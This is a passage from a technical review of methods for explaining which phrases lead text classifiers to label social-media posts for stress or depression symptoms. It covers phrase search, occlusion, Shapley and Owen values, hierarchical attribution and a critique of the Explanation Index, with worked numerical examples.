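These classifiers were not zero-shot. Swanson and colleagues trained them on labelled posts from Dreaddit, a collection of 3,553 Reddit posts that people had marked as stressed or not. The most accurate was MentalRoBERTa, a language model pretrained on mental-health forums, which reached 82% on stress and 87% on the forum. The other two in the table worked from word counts. The search ran on the 166 stressed test posts from forums on anxiety, relationships and requests for assistance, with α = 10:

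| Classifier | Average | Full text | Context-dependent | Context-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa | Stress | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | Entropy | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Small neural network | Stress | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| | Entropy | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Naive Bayes | Stress | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| | Entropy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

With MentalRoBERTa, the context-dependent phrases kept nearly all of the stress score while leaving out at least half of the post. The context-independent phrases had an average score of 0.43, below a binary classifier's usual threshold for "stressed". Many of them would presumably fail STEP's test, which requires a phrase to have the same label as the text.

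The weight α is one reason for the drop in stress probability. At α = 10, raising the entropy by 0.1 increases the search's score as much as raising the stress probability from 0 to 1, so the search favors phrases that hide the topic even if their stress probability is much lower. In tests on the two simpler classifiers, a lower α kept the stress probability higher but made the two kinds of explanation less distinct. But α was the same for all three classifiers, so it can't fully explain why the drop was so large for MentalRoBERTa. Swanson and colleagues see a possible hint that phrases revealing the topic also carry more of the stress.

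One example is a post from someone who needs money. The small neural network's context-independent phrases were "they don't have the kind", "me even just a little" and "we're so anxious that we barely leave the house due to". In the post, the first phrase is followed by "of money" and the third by "panic attacks". Those words would have pointed to the forums on assistance and anxiety, which is probably why the search cut them. The phrases are as ragged as any from ngramex because the reward doesn't favor phrases that are easy to read.

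The search was maximizing the same quantities that the table averages, so the averages are good evidence that it maximizes them well but weak evidence that it finds the right phrases. Swanson and colleagues didn't compare the search with a simple baseline, such as random phrases of the same total length.

### A problem with averaging over phrases

The main reason to search for sets is that evidence is often split between phrases, like "3 am" and "awake" in the sleep tweet. This reward can't detect such evidence. S and H are averages over phrases that the classifiers score separately, so two phrases that suggest stress only in combination both get low scores.

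Averaging also means that a second phrase can never raise the reward above that of the better phrase alone. Returning several phrases is useful only when the best one is too short to make up 20% of the text.

This reward doesn't need a tree search. A 100-token post has only 3,381 phrases of 5 to 50 tokens. One could score each phrase once, then use dynamic programming to find the exact best combination, working through the post from left to right and keeping the best total so far for each pair of phrase and token counts. At the speed Delaunay measured, scoring all the phrases would take roughly 7 to 20 seconds with one classifier. A tree search would make more sense if the classifier scored the chosen phrases joined together, because scoring each phrase separately in advance wouldn't give those scores.

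The method is easy to adapt to a zero-shot classifier. The membership score for the text's label replaces the stress probability, and the topic term can be dropped. An entailment classifier then needs one run per phrase, or one run per descriptor for each phrase if the search must also check that no other label fits the phrase better.

### Other ways to search

Delta debugging comes from software engineering, where it finds the part of an input that makes a program crash. It splits the input into pieces, tests each piece alone and then everything except that piece, and continues with whatever still causes the crash. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would prevent the crash. *DD-CAM* (2026) adapts it to image classifiers by treating an unchanged prediction as the "crash", and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the worked examples in prompts for language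 models.

Neither paper explains text labels, but the same procedure could delete words while the classifier still returns the same label. The classifier would label the remaining words together, so "3 am" and "awake" could survive as a pair. The result is minimal in that no remaining word can be deleted without changing the label, but a shorter explanation may exist elsewhere in the text. The remaining words may also be too scattered to read. Hierarchical delta debugging, a later variant, uses the input's grammar. On a syntax tree, it could delete whole branches and leave more readable phrases.

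For long texts, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed MExGen in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. MExGen first scores whole sentences by changing or removing them and measuring the effect on the output, then breaks only the most important ones into phrases or words. To form phrases, it splits a parse of the sentence until no piece exceeds a maximum length, then merges some of the short pieces back together. For a post with ten sentences of 20 words each, removing each sentence in turn takes ten runs and removing each word of the top sentence takes another 20, compared with 200 runs to remove each word in the post in turn. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used MExGen on question answering, scoring the sentences and then the words of the top-ranked one.

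Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, object that such a search can miss important words in sentences it never looks inside. In their demonstration, a language model had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The answer depended on two facts in different sentences: the only dish was steak tartare, and the customer didn't eat raw meat. A search that looked inside only the top sentence would have missed one of them. A user who divided the text by hand, isolating phrases such as "signature and only dish", raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96.

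In a small comparison with four experts, Boyle and colleagues found that explanations built on hand-chosen segments won 64% of the time, compared with 28% for MExGen and 8% for PartitionSHAP, both automatic methods. They attribute this partly to automatic methods producing n-grams that don't match how people divide text.

A search can also directly optimize a measure of faithfulness. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, looked for the ranking of words that makes the classifier's score fall most when the top-ranked words are removed and least when only those words are kept. A 19-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings. On a sentiment classifier, beam search scored 0.72 on a measure combining both criteria, compared with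 0.65 for LIME and 0.58 for SHAP, two standard methods.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that an explanation tuned to one measure does badly on others, but they tested a single trained classifier on short film-review sentences. Their method also ranks separate words, so it would need a further step to produce phrases.

### The three sources of candidates compared

The table assumes that one call to the classifier scores a phrase against every label. The row for tree search uses the limits that Swanson and colleagues set and counts the different phrases that could appear in an explanation.

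| Method | Phrases in 20 words | Phrases in 100 words | Model calls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP, binary tree | 39 | 199 | One per phrase | Misses phrases that cross grammatical boundaries |
| ngramex, sliding window, n = 3 | 18 | 98 | One per phrase and one for the whole text | Cuts phrases in half or adds stray words |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Up to 81 | Up to 3,381 | Two per phrase scored, one for the label and one for the topic | Returns ragged phrases and misses evidence that works only in combination |

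## Scoring a phrase on its own, by removal, or in combination

A list of candidate phrases becomes an explanation only once the phrases have scores. STEP and ngramex use the simplest scoring method, which is to give each phrase to the classifier as if it were a whole text. If f(x) is the membership score of a text x for the assigned label, a phrase p gets the score f(p), regardless of the words around it.

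Scoring a phrase on its own suits the Alberta group's aim of finding phrases that express the label. But these classifiers are meant for sentences, and they have to assign a symptom even to a fragment such as "like", which doesn't describe one.

### How well do classifiers score fragments?

Sentence encoders and entailment classifiers learn mostly from whole sentences, so a phrase like "No one" is an unusual input. Farruque suspected a similar problem with label descriptors, which are also short, and tried converting the encoder's vectors into a space of word vectors trained on depression-related text. The conversion did not improve tweet labelling; the best version with it scored 0.47 and the best without it scored 0.51. These scores don't measure whether the conversion would improve explanations.

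Farruque and colleagues concluded from their Explanation Index that entailment scores are worse than cosine similarity at finding the telling phrases in a tweet. BART labelled the tweets most accurately, but its STEP explanations averaged 0.13 on the index, compared with 0.24 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.16 for averaged word vectors. The index doesn't measure how telling a phrase is, so BART's low score isn't evidence that its phrases were less telling. BART may have scored low simply because it kept fewer phrases or longer ones.

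In the thesis, Farruque repeated the comparison on the larger set of tweets, and the pattern mostly disappeared:

| Classifier and descriptors | Type of score | Average index score with STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder, SSToT | Cosine | 0.23 |
| BART, "All" | Entailment | 0.14 |
| Averaged word vectors, DSM-5 and MADRS headings | Cosine | 0.13 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, "All" | Cosine | 0.12 |

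BART now scored above two of the three cosine models. The first and last rows use the same encoder with different descriptors, so the descriptors made more difference than the type of score. Farruque guessed that the phrases are too short for word-embedding and entailment models. This is also hard to accept for word embeddings, since a word vector represents a single word.

The guess is more plausible for entailment classifiers, but rewording the input may help. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, used BART to classify single words from product reviews. They put each word into the sentence "In Amazon reviews of [category] products, word w is y", where y was "positive" or "negative", rather than passing the word alone. Across 600 words, BART's probabilities had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements of the same words. Choosing between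 two opposite sentiments is easier than choosing among nine symptoms, but anyone using STEP with an entailment classifier could easily try a sentence like "The phrase 'still awake' describes insomnia".

### Forced choices and how to avoid them

Forcing the classifier to give every phrase a label can produce accidental explanations. If there are ten labels and the classifier spreads meaningless fragments evenly among them, one fragment in ten will match the tweet's label by chance. A 20-word tweet with 39 phrases in its tree could then have about four accidental explanations if most of those phrases were meaningless.

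Empty phrases are probably not spread evenly across the labels. If the encoder places most of them closest to "feeling worthless", tweets with that label will seem to have plenty of evidence and other tweets will seem to have little. A developer can check for this by classifying phrases like "and I am" or "of the" and counting how many get each label.

One remedy is a minimum score, and another is a minimum margin over the best other label. The invented scores for "No one understands me" show how the two differ:

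| Phrase | Score for worthlessness | Best other label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| No one understands me | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| me | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

A minimum score of 0.30 removes only "me". A minimum margin of 0.10 also removes the whole tweet, which is a useful warning that its top two labels were nearly tied. The margin has to be measured against another label, because "insomnia" and "hypersomnia" can both score highly for a phrase that clearly expresses disturbed sleep.

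Neither remedy has an obvious threshold for cosine similarity, because typical values differ between models. One could score phrases from tweets that express no symptom and choose a threshold that rejects nearly all of them. Entailment probabilities are easier to interpret. Qu and colleagues required a probability above 0.8 when they searched for phrases that explain how people use a word. Starting from the word, they added up to five words on each side and kept the shortest phrase that passed, which avoids fixing a phrase length in advance. For "problems", this gave "no more problems".

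A threshold also has to apply to the right number, because some of the newer models return a "confidence" next to the probabilities. Delaunay found that this confidence measures how concentrated the probabilities are. For three options with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the formula in four of the models gives a confidence of 0.63, while the formula in a fifth gives 0.84. A minimum confidence of 0.8 would therefore reject the phrase on the first four models and accept it on the fifth, although the probabilities are identical.

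A third remedy is to add a "none of these" option. This suits models that divide probability among a list of options, provided the whole text and its phrases get the same list. It works less well for embedding models, because cosine similarity would measure how closely a phrase resembles the words "none of these". These models need decoy descriptors for ordinary subjects instead, such as food, work or travel.

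The newer models also accept yes/no questions, such as "Does this phrase describe disturbed sleep?" Each label then gets a separate answer, so a phrase can match none of them. The questions should go in separate requests, because Delaunay found that some models' answers change when several questions are sent at once.

### What a word conveys and what it does

Even with a perfect score for a phrase alone, we wouldn't know how the phrase affected the label of the full text. For example, Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews, 200,000 for each of five product categories. The words with the largest weights included "problems" as evidence for a positive review and "fit" as evidence for a negative one.

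The word "problems" can signal a positive review because happy customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The word "fit" can signal a negative one because people expect a product to fit and mostly mention it when it doesn't. The classifiers worked from single words and ignored common function words, which usually include "no", so they attached the sentiment of the whole phrase to "problems". People who saw such words without any help guessed the sentiment correctly only half the time, no better than chance.

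BART rated the word "problems" negative when given it alone, as most people would. The study therefore separates what a word conveys alone from its effect on a particular classifier. The high correlation between BART and human judgements suggests that a zero-shot classifier's scores for isolated phrases mostly measure what the phrases convey alone. These scores are useful for finding phrases that express a label. For the same reason, STEP's phrases can look convincing to people whether or not they influenced the classifier.

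A zero-shot classifier has no trained weight for "problems", but context can have a similar effect. In a review that says "no more problems", the word "problems" would score as negative on its own, but removing it might well make the review look less positive.

### Removing the phrase

The most direct way to measure influence is to remove the phrase and see how far the score falls. This is called occlusion, or leave-one-out when applied to one word or phrase at a time:

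removal(p) = f(x) − f(x without p)

It takes one run for the full text and one for each phrase. The table below uses the tweet "Can't sleep. Awake at 3 am." as an example. The scores 0.989 and 0.943 come from an example by Delaunay about a hospital triage note with two redundant warning signs, and the other two are invented.

| Text given to the classifier | Score for disturbed sleep |
|---|---|
| Can't sleep. Awake at 3 am. | 0.989 |
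| Can't sleep. | 0.943 |
| Awake at 3 am. | 0.881 |
| (empty) | 0.119 |

Each phrase gets a high score on its own. Removing "Awake at 3 am" lowers the score by only 0.046, and removing "Can't sleep" lowers it by 0.108, because the remaining phrase keeps the score high. Removal scores alone could therefore make both phrases look less important than they are.

Removal can also give a phrase a negative score, which isolated scoring can't do when the score is a probability. For example, removing "nobody could say" from "nobody could say I sleep badly" should raise the score for disturbed sleep, correctly showing that those words count against the label.

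However, removal also produces fragments. Removing "No one" from "No one understands me" leaves "understands me", which has the opposite meaning, so the change in score reflects both the loss of "No one" and the reversed meaning of the rest. Software can instead replace the words with a placeholder. SHAP, a widely used attribution library, inserts the model's mask token, or "…" if the model has none, and can merge consecutive masked words into one placeholder. Placeholders keep the other words in position but may be unfamiliar to the model, and Delaunay's explanations did worse with them than with plain deletion.

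For financial text, *Shapley in Context* (2026) defines a set of words that could appear in each position. If a company reports "strong" earnings, the alternatives might be "weak", "expected" and "solid". Replacing a phrase with plausible alternatives keeps the text readable. The score then measures the effect of replacing the phrase rather than removing it, so it depends on the alternatives.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

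Shapley values deal with redundancy by considering each phrase in many contexts. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are n phrases that don't overlap, and f(S) is the classifier's score when only the phrases in the set S remain. The Shapley value of phrase i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other phrases. The second bracket is what phrase i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average gain from adding phrase i when the phrases arrive in random order.

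With only two phrases, this is the average of adding the phrase to an empty text and adding it to the other phrase:

- "Can't sleep": ½ × [(0.943 − 0.119) + (0.989 − 0.881)] = 0.466
- "Awake at 3 am": ½ × [(0.881 − 0.119) + (0.989 − 0.943)] = 0.404

The two values add up to 0.870, the difference between the tweet's score and an empty text's score. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

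The players can't overlap, so STEP's nested phrases can't all take part in the same calculation. One solution is to calculate a value for each word and add up the values within each phrase. *TokenShapley* (2025) does this to trace parts of a language model's answer back to the text the model was given. But the sum generally differs from the value the phrase would get as a single player.

The related Banzhaf value doesn't have this problem when merging two players. It weights every set S in the formula equally, and as Chen and Jordan note, a merged pair then gets exactly the sum of its members' values. However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total.

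Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the players. For 20 words, that takes 2²⁰, or about a million, runs of the classifier. KernelSHAP, the standard approximation, scores a sample of subsets, such as Delaunay's 512, and fits a weighted regression to the results. Many of these subsets leave out half the words or more, so many of the runs are on scattered fragments, even though the goal is to explain a whole sentence.

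### Interactions between two phrases

Suppose two phrases get equal Shapley values. They might be redundant, so that either would have been enough, or they might have an effect only together. The Shapley values don't distinguish these cases, but an interaction score does. For phrases i and j, added to a set S of other phrases, it is

f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

For the two sleep phrases, with S empty, this gives 0.989 − 0.943 − 0.881 + 0.119 ≈ −0.72. A negative value means the phrases' contributions overlap.

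The other sleep tweet, "It's 3 am, and I am still awake," should work differently. Suppose "3 am" alone scores 0.10, "still awake" alone scores 0.30, the two together score 0.80, and an empty text scores 0.05. The interaction is then +0.45. STEP would probably discard "3 am" because it expresses no symptom on its own, even though its Shapley value is more than half that of "still awake" (0.275 versus 0.475).

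The choice of S matters. The cheapest approach starts from the full text and removes each phrase, then both. With three redundant phrases, removing any two still leaves the third, all four scores stay high, and the interaction comes out near zero. The Shapley interaction index avoids this by averaging over every set S of the other phrases:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S) ]

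Delaunay kept the computation manageable by first finding the highest-scoring words and then calculating interactions only among those. Six words have just 64 subsets to score.

All these interaction scores are symmetric, so the interaction of "No" with "one understands me" equals that of "one understands me" with "No". But people tend to think of negation as one part changing the meaning of another. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) proposes directional scores, which measure how much one feature changes another's attribution. The method can break down any single-feature attribution this way, so in principle it could show how much of the attribution for "understands me" depends on "No one".

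### Why probabilities near 1 hide contributions

The classifier in the worked example was so certain that removing a strong phrase hardly changed its score. A probability can't rise above 1, so extra evidence has little visible effect once the score is close to it. Log-odds remove this ceiling:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. In Delaunay's example, the probability falls by only 0.046, from 0.989 to 0.943, but the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8, which is as large a drop as when a probability falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

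For "Can't sleep. Awake at 3 am.", the log-odds are 4.5 for the full tweet, 2.8 and 2.0 for the separate phrases, and −2.0 for an empty text:

| Score | "Can't sleep" | "Awake at 3 am" |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, as a probability | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| Removal, in probability | 0.108 | 0.046 |
| Removal, in log-odds | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Shapley value, in probability | 0.466 | 0.404 |
| Shapley value, in log-odds | 3.65 | 2.85 |

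The interaction is −2.3 in log-odds, about a third of the total rise of 6.5. In probabilities, it was more than four fifths of the total, so a good part of the apparent redundancy arose because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Converting probabilities to log-odds requires no further runs of the classifier. With more than two options, one can compare the assigned label's probability with the combined probability of all the others, as Delaunay did.

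Log-odds have the opposite weakness, exaggerating small changes near zero. A fall from 0.002 to 0.0002 makes no practical difference, but it changes the log-odds by 2.3, more than the fall from 0.989 to 0.943 does. Delaunay limited this effect by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and any above 0.9999 as 0.9999. In those tests, log-odds identified redundant pairs of words better, while plain probabilities were slightly better for pairs that worked only together, where most of the scores are close to zero.

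None of this applies directly to cosine similarity, which isn't a probability and can be negative. With an embedding model, one can use the change in similarity itself.

### Scoring phrases inside phrases

The methods described so far score separate phrases or pairs. Hierarchical attribution methods score phrases at several levels, from single words to the whole text, so a reader can see where adding a word changes the result. Some need a parser, and others build their own hierarchy.

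The method most similar to STEP is Chen and Jordan's LS-Tree, which also uses a constituency parser. Like STEP, it scores the words under each node without the rest of the sentence, but it replaces the removed words with padding. It then subtracts the score of an empty text, which cancels any general preference for one label, so the set of words S under a node gets the value v(S) = f(S) − f(∅).

The next step is to look for one weight ψᵢ per word such that the weights under each node add up to that node's score. This is usually impossible, so LS-Tree minimizes the squared error over all nodes:

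Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψᵢ ]²

where the inner sum covers the words in S. To measure interaction at a node, it compares the fitted weights with and without that node's score, leaving out all the nodes above it. If the words simply add up, including the node changes nothing.

If we treat the two sleep phrases as words and score them in log-odds, v is 4.8 for "Can't sleep", 4.0 for "Awake at 3 am" and 6.5 for the whole tweet. Without the whole tweet, the weights are 4.8 and 4.0. Including it lowers them to 4.03 and 3.23, because the two phrases together score less than the sum of their separate scores. The total change in the weights, −1.53, is the interaction score, and it has the same sign as before.

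LS-Tree runs the classifier on the same phrases as STEP, plus the empty text. A program that stores all of STEP's scores, including those of rejected phrases, could therefore calculate LS-Tree's weights with almost no extra computation. Log-odds would work better than the log probability that Chen and Jordan chose, because log probability expands differences near 0 but not near 1, where the fall from 0.989 to 0.943 changes it by only 0.05.

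Chen and Jordan also used LS-Tree to measure how far different models were from adding up words. On three sets of reviews, they compared each model's word weights with those of a linear classifier. The correlation was 0.32 to 0.48 for BERT and 0.44 to 0.68 for two older kinds of neural network. In one film review, BERT's strongest interaction occurred where "funny" joined "but perilously slight". Scoring each phrase separately would not show that kind of reversal.

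Contextual decomposition, from 2018, divided a neural network's internal values, layer by layer, into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else, so it needed access to the inside of the model. A 2019 extension built a hierarchy without a parser by starting from single words and merging them.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proposed two requirements for such scores. A phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores, and it should not depend on the words around the phrase. They showed mathematically that contextual decomposition does not meet these requirements. Scoring a phrase by removing it from its original text also fails the second requirement, as the two sleep phrases show.

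Their Sampling and Occlusion method keeps the phrase but replaces the words near it with others that a language model suggests. It does this many times, removes the phrase from each version, and averages the change:

score(p) = average of [ f(x′) − f(x′ without p) ]

where x′ is a version of the text with new words around p. For "still awake", the versions might include "and he was still awake then" or "but we are still awake here". The classifier sees something close to a sentence each time, which reduces the problem of fragments without tying the score to one context. A second method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the same idea to the model's internal values. Both did better than earlier hierarchical methods in tests with people and on automatic measures.

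These sampled scores deliberately ignore the original context, so they can't show that "nobody could say" cancels "I sleep badly" unless one also scores the longer phrase containing both. The hierarchy matters because it supplies these longer phrases, and it can come from a parser or from clustering.

HEDGE, from 2020, builds its hierarchy from the top down, starting with the whole text and repeatedly splitting it where the parts on either side interact least. It scores each piece alone by the predicted label's margin over the best other label, which is one remedy for forced choice. Boyle and colleagues note that this kind of hierarchy lets users check whether a model combines words sensibly. HEDGE is slow because it has to estimate many interactions. *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models* (Nie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method, HETSG, which finds an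 important position in the text and then decides in which direction it interacts, without going through every pair of words. In the paper's tests on six datasets, HETSG was faster than earlier methods and its explanations were competitive in quality.

### SHAP's partition tree

The partition explainer in SHAP is probably the easiest hierarchical method to use today, and it works with any classifier. It calculates Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in nested groups. It first divides the credit among the largest groups, then divides each group's share among its members, and so on down to single words. The members' values therefore add up to the group's value (*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, 2026).

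The groups also reduce computation. *ShapBPT* (2026), which applies the method to images, points out that the method tests only combinations that keep groups in other branches intact. Suppose the tree for "No one understands me" has the groups "No one" and "understands me". When the method divides the credit within "No one", the other group is either fully present or fully absent, so the method never scores "No … me". With a balanced tree, the computation grows with the square of the number of words instead of doubling with each word.

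SHAP's default tree for text is not a syntax tree, and it can separate parts of the same word. SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation* uses log-odds to explain an output of BART for the premise "A boy is jumping on skateboard in the middle of a red bridge" and the hypothesis "The boy skates down the sidewalk". The model splits "skates" into "sk" and "ates", and SHAP's tree pairs "boy" with "sk" and "ates" with "down". The tokens of "A boy is jumping on skateboard" all have the same value, presumably because the calculation stopped before dividing that group.

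The phrase "the sidewalk", in the hypothesis, has the largest values for "contradiction". In zero-shot classification, the hypothesis names the label, so this kind of explanation would attribute part of the prediction to the label's name. To explain a tweet's label, one should keep the hypothesis fixed and mask only words in the tweet.

Better groups may well give better explanations. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that the quality of Owen values depends critically on the choice of groups, although their experiments covered images and tables, not text. SHAP lets users supply their own tree, and a syntax tree is an obvious candidate. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses a very similar method to divide a single reward among the parts of a language model's response. It parses the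 response into nested phrases, then uses SHAP to calculate the Owen values that set each part's share.

| Method | Where the hierarchy comes from | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LS-Tree | A parser | Scores only |
| Contextual decomposition, 2019 extension | Merges words from the bottom up | Internal values |
| Sampling and Occlusion | A parser or clustering | Scores only, plus a separate language model |
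| HEDGE | Splits the text from the top down | Scores only |
| SHAP's partition explainer | Pairs of neighboring tokens, or a tree the user supplies | Scores only |

Someone who has STEP's syntax tree could therefore pass it to SHAP and get an attribution for every phrase STEP considers. SHAP's tree format joins two pieces at a time, so a flat phrase like "am still awake" first needs an extra level in the tree. Joining "still" and "awake" before adding "am" would also give a score to "still awake", which isn't a phrase in the original tree.

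## Choosing between short and long explanations

A ranked list of phrases is often too long to show in full. On a 20-word tweet, STEP could keep up to 39 phrases, many of them nested inside one another. Someone has to choose how many phrases to show and how long they should be. Farruque and colleagues designed the Explanation Index to favor several short explanations over a single explanation or a long one.

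### How the index works

Suppose the list for a text contains n phrases, sorted by membership score. The phrase eᵢ gets the score

EIᵢ = (1 − length of eᵢ / length of text) × (1 − rank of eᵢ / n) × relevance of eᵢ

where lengths are in words, and relevance is 1 if the phrase has the same label as the text and 0 if not. The index for the text is the average over its phrases:

EI = (EI₁ + … + EIₙ) / n

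The first factor favors short phrases and gives 0 to a phrase that covers the whole text. The second gives more weight to phrases near the top of the list. The third, relevance, is always 1 for STEP and ngramex, because they store only phrases that have the text's label. It would affect the index only for a list from another method, such as the phrases with the highest Shapley values.

The definition doesn't make clear whether the top phrase has rank 0 or rank 1. The formula numbers the phrases from 1 but starts the sum at 0. This sounds like a detail, but it reverses what the index rewards. Take the five-word tweet "I feel like utter shit", and suppose the list contains only "shit". Its length factor is 0.8. If ranks start at 1, its rank factor is 1 − 1/1 = 0, so the index is 0. If ranks start at 0, the index is 0.80. Now add "utter shit" in second place:

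- Ranks from 1: (0.8 × ½ + 0.6 × 0) / 2 = 0.20
- Ranks from 0: (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × ½) / 2 = 0.55

The second phrase raises the score from 0 to 0.20 if ranks start at 1, but lowers it from 0.80 to 0.55 under the other numbering. Farruque and colleagues write that the index is higher for several explanations than for one, which holds only if ranks start at 1, so the calculations below use that numbering unless otherwise noted.

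The preprint gives the range of the index as 0 to 1, but the ceiling is lower than that. The rank factors average (n − 1)/(2n), and every length factor is below 1, so the index always stays below these limits, except that a single phrase scores exactly 0:

| Phrases in the list | Upper limit of the index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.45 |

No list can reach 0.5, however good its phrases are.

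The last phrase in a list always contributes 0, so its length doesn't affect the score. "Utter shit" raised the score only because "shit" was no longer last. Putting the whole tweet second would also have given 0.20, although it tells the reader nothing new. If the whole tweet ranks first and "shit" second, the score is 0. The reader sees the same two phrases either way, and a tiny difference in membership score could decide their order.

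Returning many short phrases is the easiest way to get a high score. Listing all five words of the tweet separately gives 0.8 × 4/10 = 0.32, which is higher than any average the Alberta group reports for its methods. A broken classifier could produce such a list. If the classifier labelled every input "feeling worthless", STEP would keep all nine phrases in the tweet's binary tree, and the index would be between 0.18 and 0.33, depending on the phrases' order.

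### The published scores

Farruque and colleagues averaged the index over tweets for the best classifier of each kind:

| Classifier and descriptors | STEP | ngramex |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder, SSToT | 0.244 | 0.198 |
| Averaged depression word vectors, DSM-5 and MADRS headings | 0.161 | 0.177 |
| BART, MADRS headings | 0.126 | 0.140 |

According to the preprint, Farruque and colleagues included only correctly labelled tweets from one of their test sets. That set held about 50 tweets, so each average probably covers a few dozen at most, and presumably different tweets for each classifier. The standard deviations are 0.10 to 0.13, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between STEP and ngramex mean very little.

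On the 539 tweets in the thesis, Farruque got these averages for the two methods:

| Classifier and descriptors | STEP | ngramex |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder, SSToT | 0.233 | 0.192 |
| BART, "All" | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| Averaged depression word vectors, DSM-5 and MADRS headings | 0.131 | 0.187 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, "All" | 0.121 | 0.098 |

With STEP, the Universal Sentence Encoder with SSToT scored significantly higher than the other models (paired t-test, p < 0.05). The test compared classifiers, so it doesn't show whether STEP is better than ngramex. STEP scores higher than ngramex with the Universal Sentence Encoder, but lower with word vectors and BART.

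The conference paper suggests that STEP's lead with the Universal Sentence Encoder could come from its phrases being more semantically consistent. The thesis offers the same explanation where ngramex is ahead. Neither use of it is convincing, because nothing in the index measures consistency. For ngramex, the index doesn't even depend on which phrases it returns. All trigrams have the same length, so a tweet of L words with n matching trigrams always scores

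(1 − 3/L) × (n − 1)/(2n)

For example, a 20-word tweet with five matching trigrams scores 0.34, whatever those trigrams are. STEP's list always includes the whole tweet, which contributes 0, so the score falls if the whole tweet ranks near the top.

The group acknowledges some of these problems in the preprint, which calls the index "not a fool proof scoring system" and leaves a penalty for less meaningful phrases to future work. Farruque adds in the thesis that human judges are needed to test whether the index matches people's idea of a good explanation. Until someone runs that test, a higher index is not evidence of a better explanation.

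### Two tweets on which STEP and ngramex disagree

The group printed two tweets to show how the methods' scores can differ:

| Tweet | STEP's top two | STEP's index | ngramex's top two | ngramex's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one understands me | "No one", "No one understands me" | 0.15 | "No one understands", "one understands me" | 0.10 |
| I feel like utter shit | "feel like utter shit", "shit" | 0.18 | "I feel like", "feel like utter" | 0.21 |

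They attribute both results to length, since ngramex's top phrase is almost as long as the first tweet and STEP's is almost as long as the second. They also judge STEP's phrases on the second tweet to be better, although their own index ranks ngramex first there. I agree with them, since neither of ngramex's phrases contains the word that matters. The index's ranking is arguably wrong on the first tweet too, because "No one understands" conveys much more of the complaint than "No one".

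The printed text doesn't reproduce these scores exactly, probably because the group paraphrased the tweets to protect their writers. "No one understands me" has only two trigrams, which would give an ngramex score of 0.06, or 0.19 if ranks start at 0. The published scores of 0.15 and 0.10 both match exactly if the tweet has five words and each list contains just the two printed phrases. Perhaps the original had one more word, or the software counted a full stop. This match also supports the reading that ranks start at 1. The second tweet's score is harder to explain. With five words, the tweet has at most three trigrams, which limits ngramex to 0.13, well below the published 0.21.

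### The fewest words that keep the label

One can also set a requirement and look for the shortest explanation that meets it, instead of scoring a list. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed sufficient input subsets. Each is a minimal set of words that keeps the classifier's score at or above a threshold τ when the other words are missing. A text can have several such subsets that share no words, and the text left after removing them all must score below τ.

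Trying every set of words would take far too long, so they work backwards:

1. Remove the word whose removal leaves the highest score. Repeat until no words remain.
2. Put the words back in reverse order, starting with the one removed last, until the score reaches τ. These words are the first subset.
3. Delete that subset from the text. If the remaining words still reach τ, search them for another subset. Otherwise, stop.

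The first step removes every word, even after the score drops below the threshold, because the score can recover as more words are removed. Carter and colleagues replaced each removed word with an average word vector, but with a classifier that accepts only text, one would delete the word instead.

These scores for "feeling worthless" on the same tweet are made up, but they match STEP's ranking of its top two phrases. The last two columns will be useful later.

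| Words kept | Score | Minus 0.01 per word | Minus 0.02 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel like utter shit | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| feel like utter shit | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| like utter shit | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| utter shit | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| shit | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

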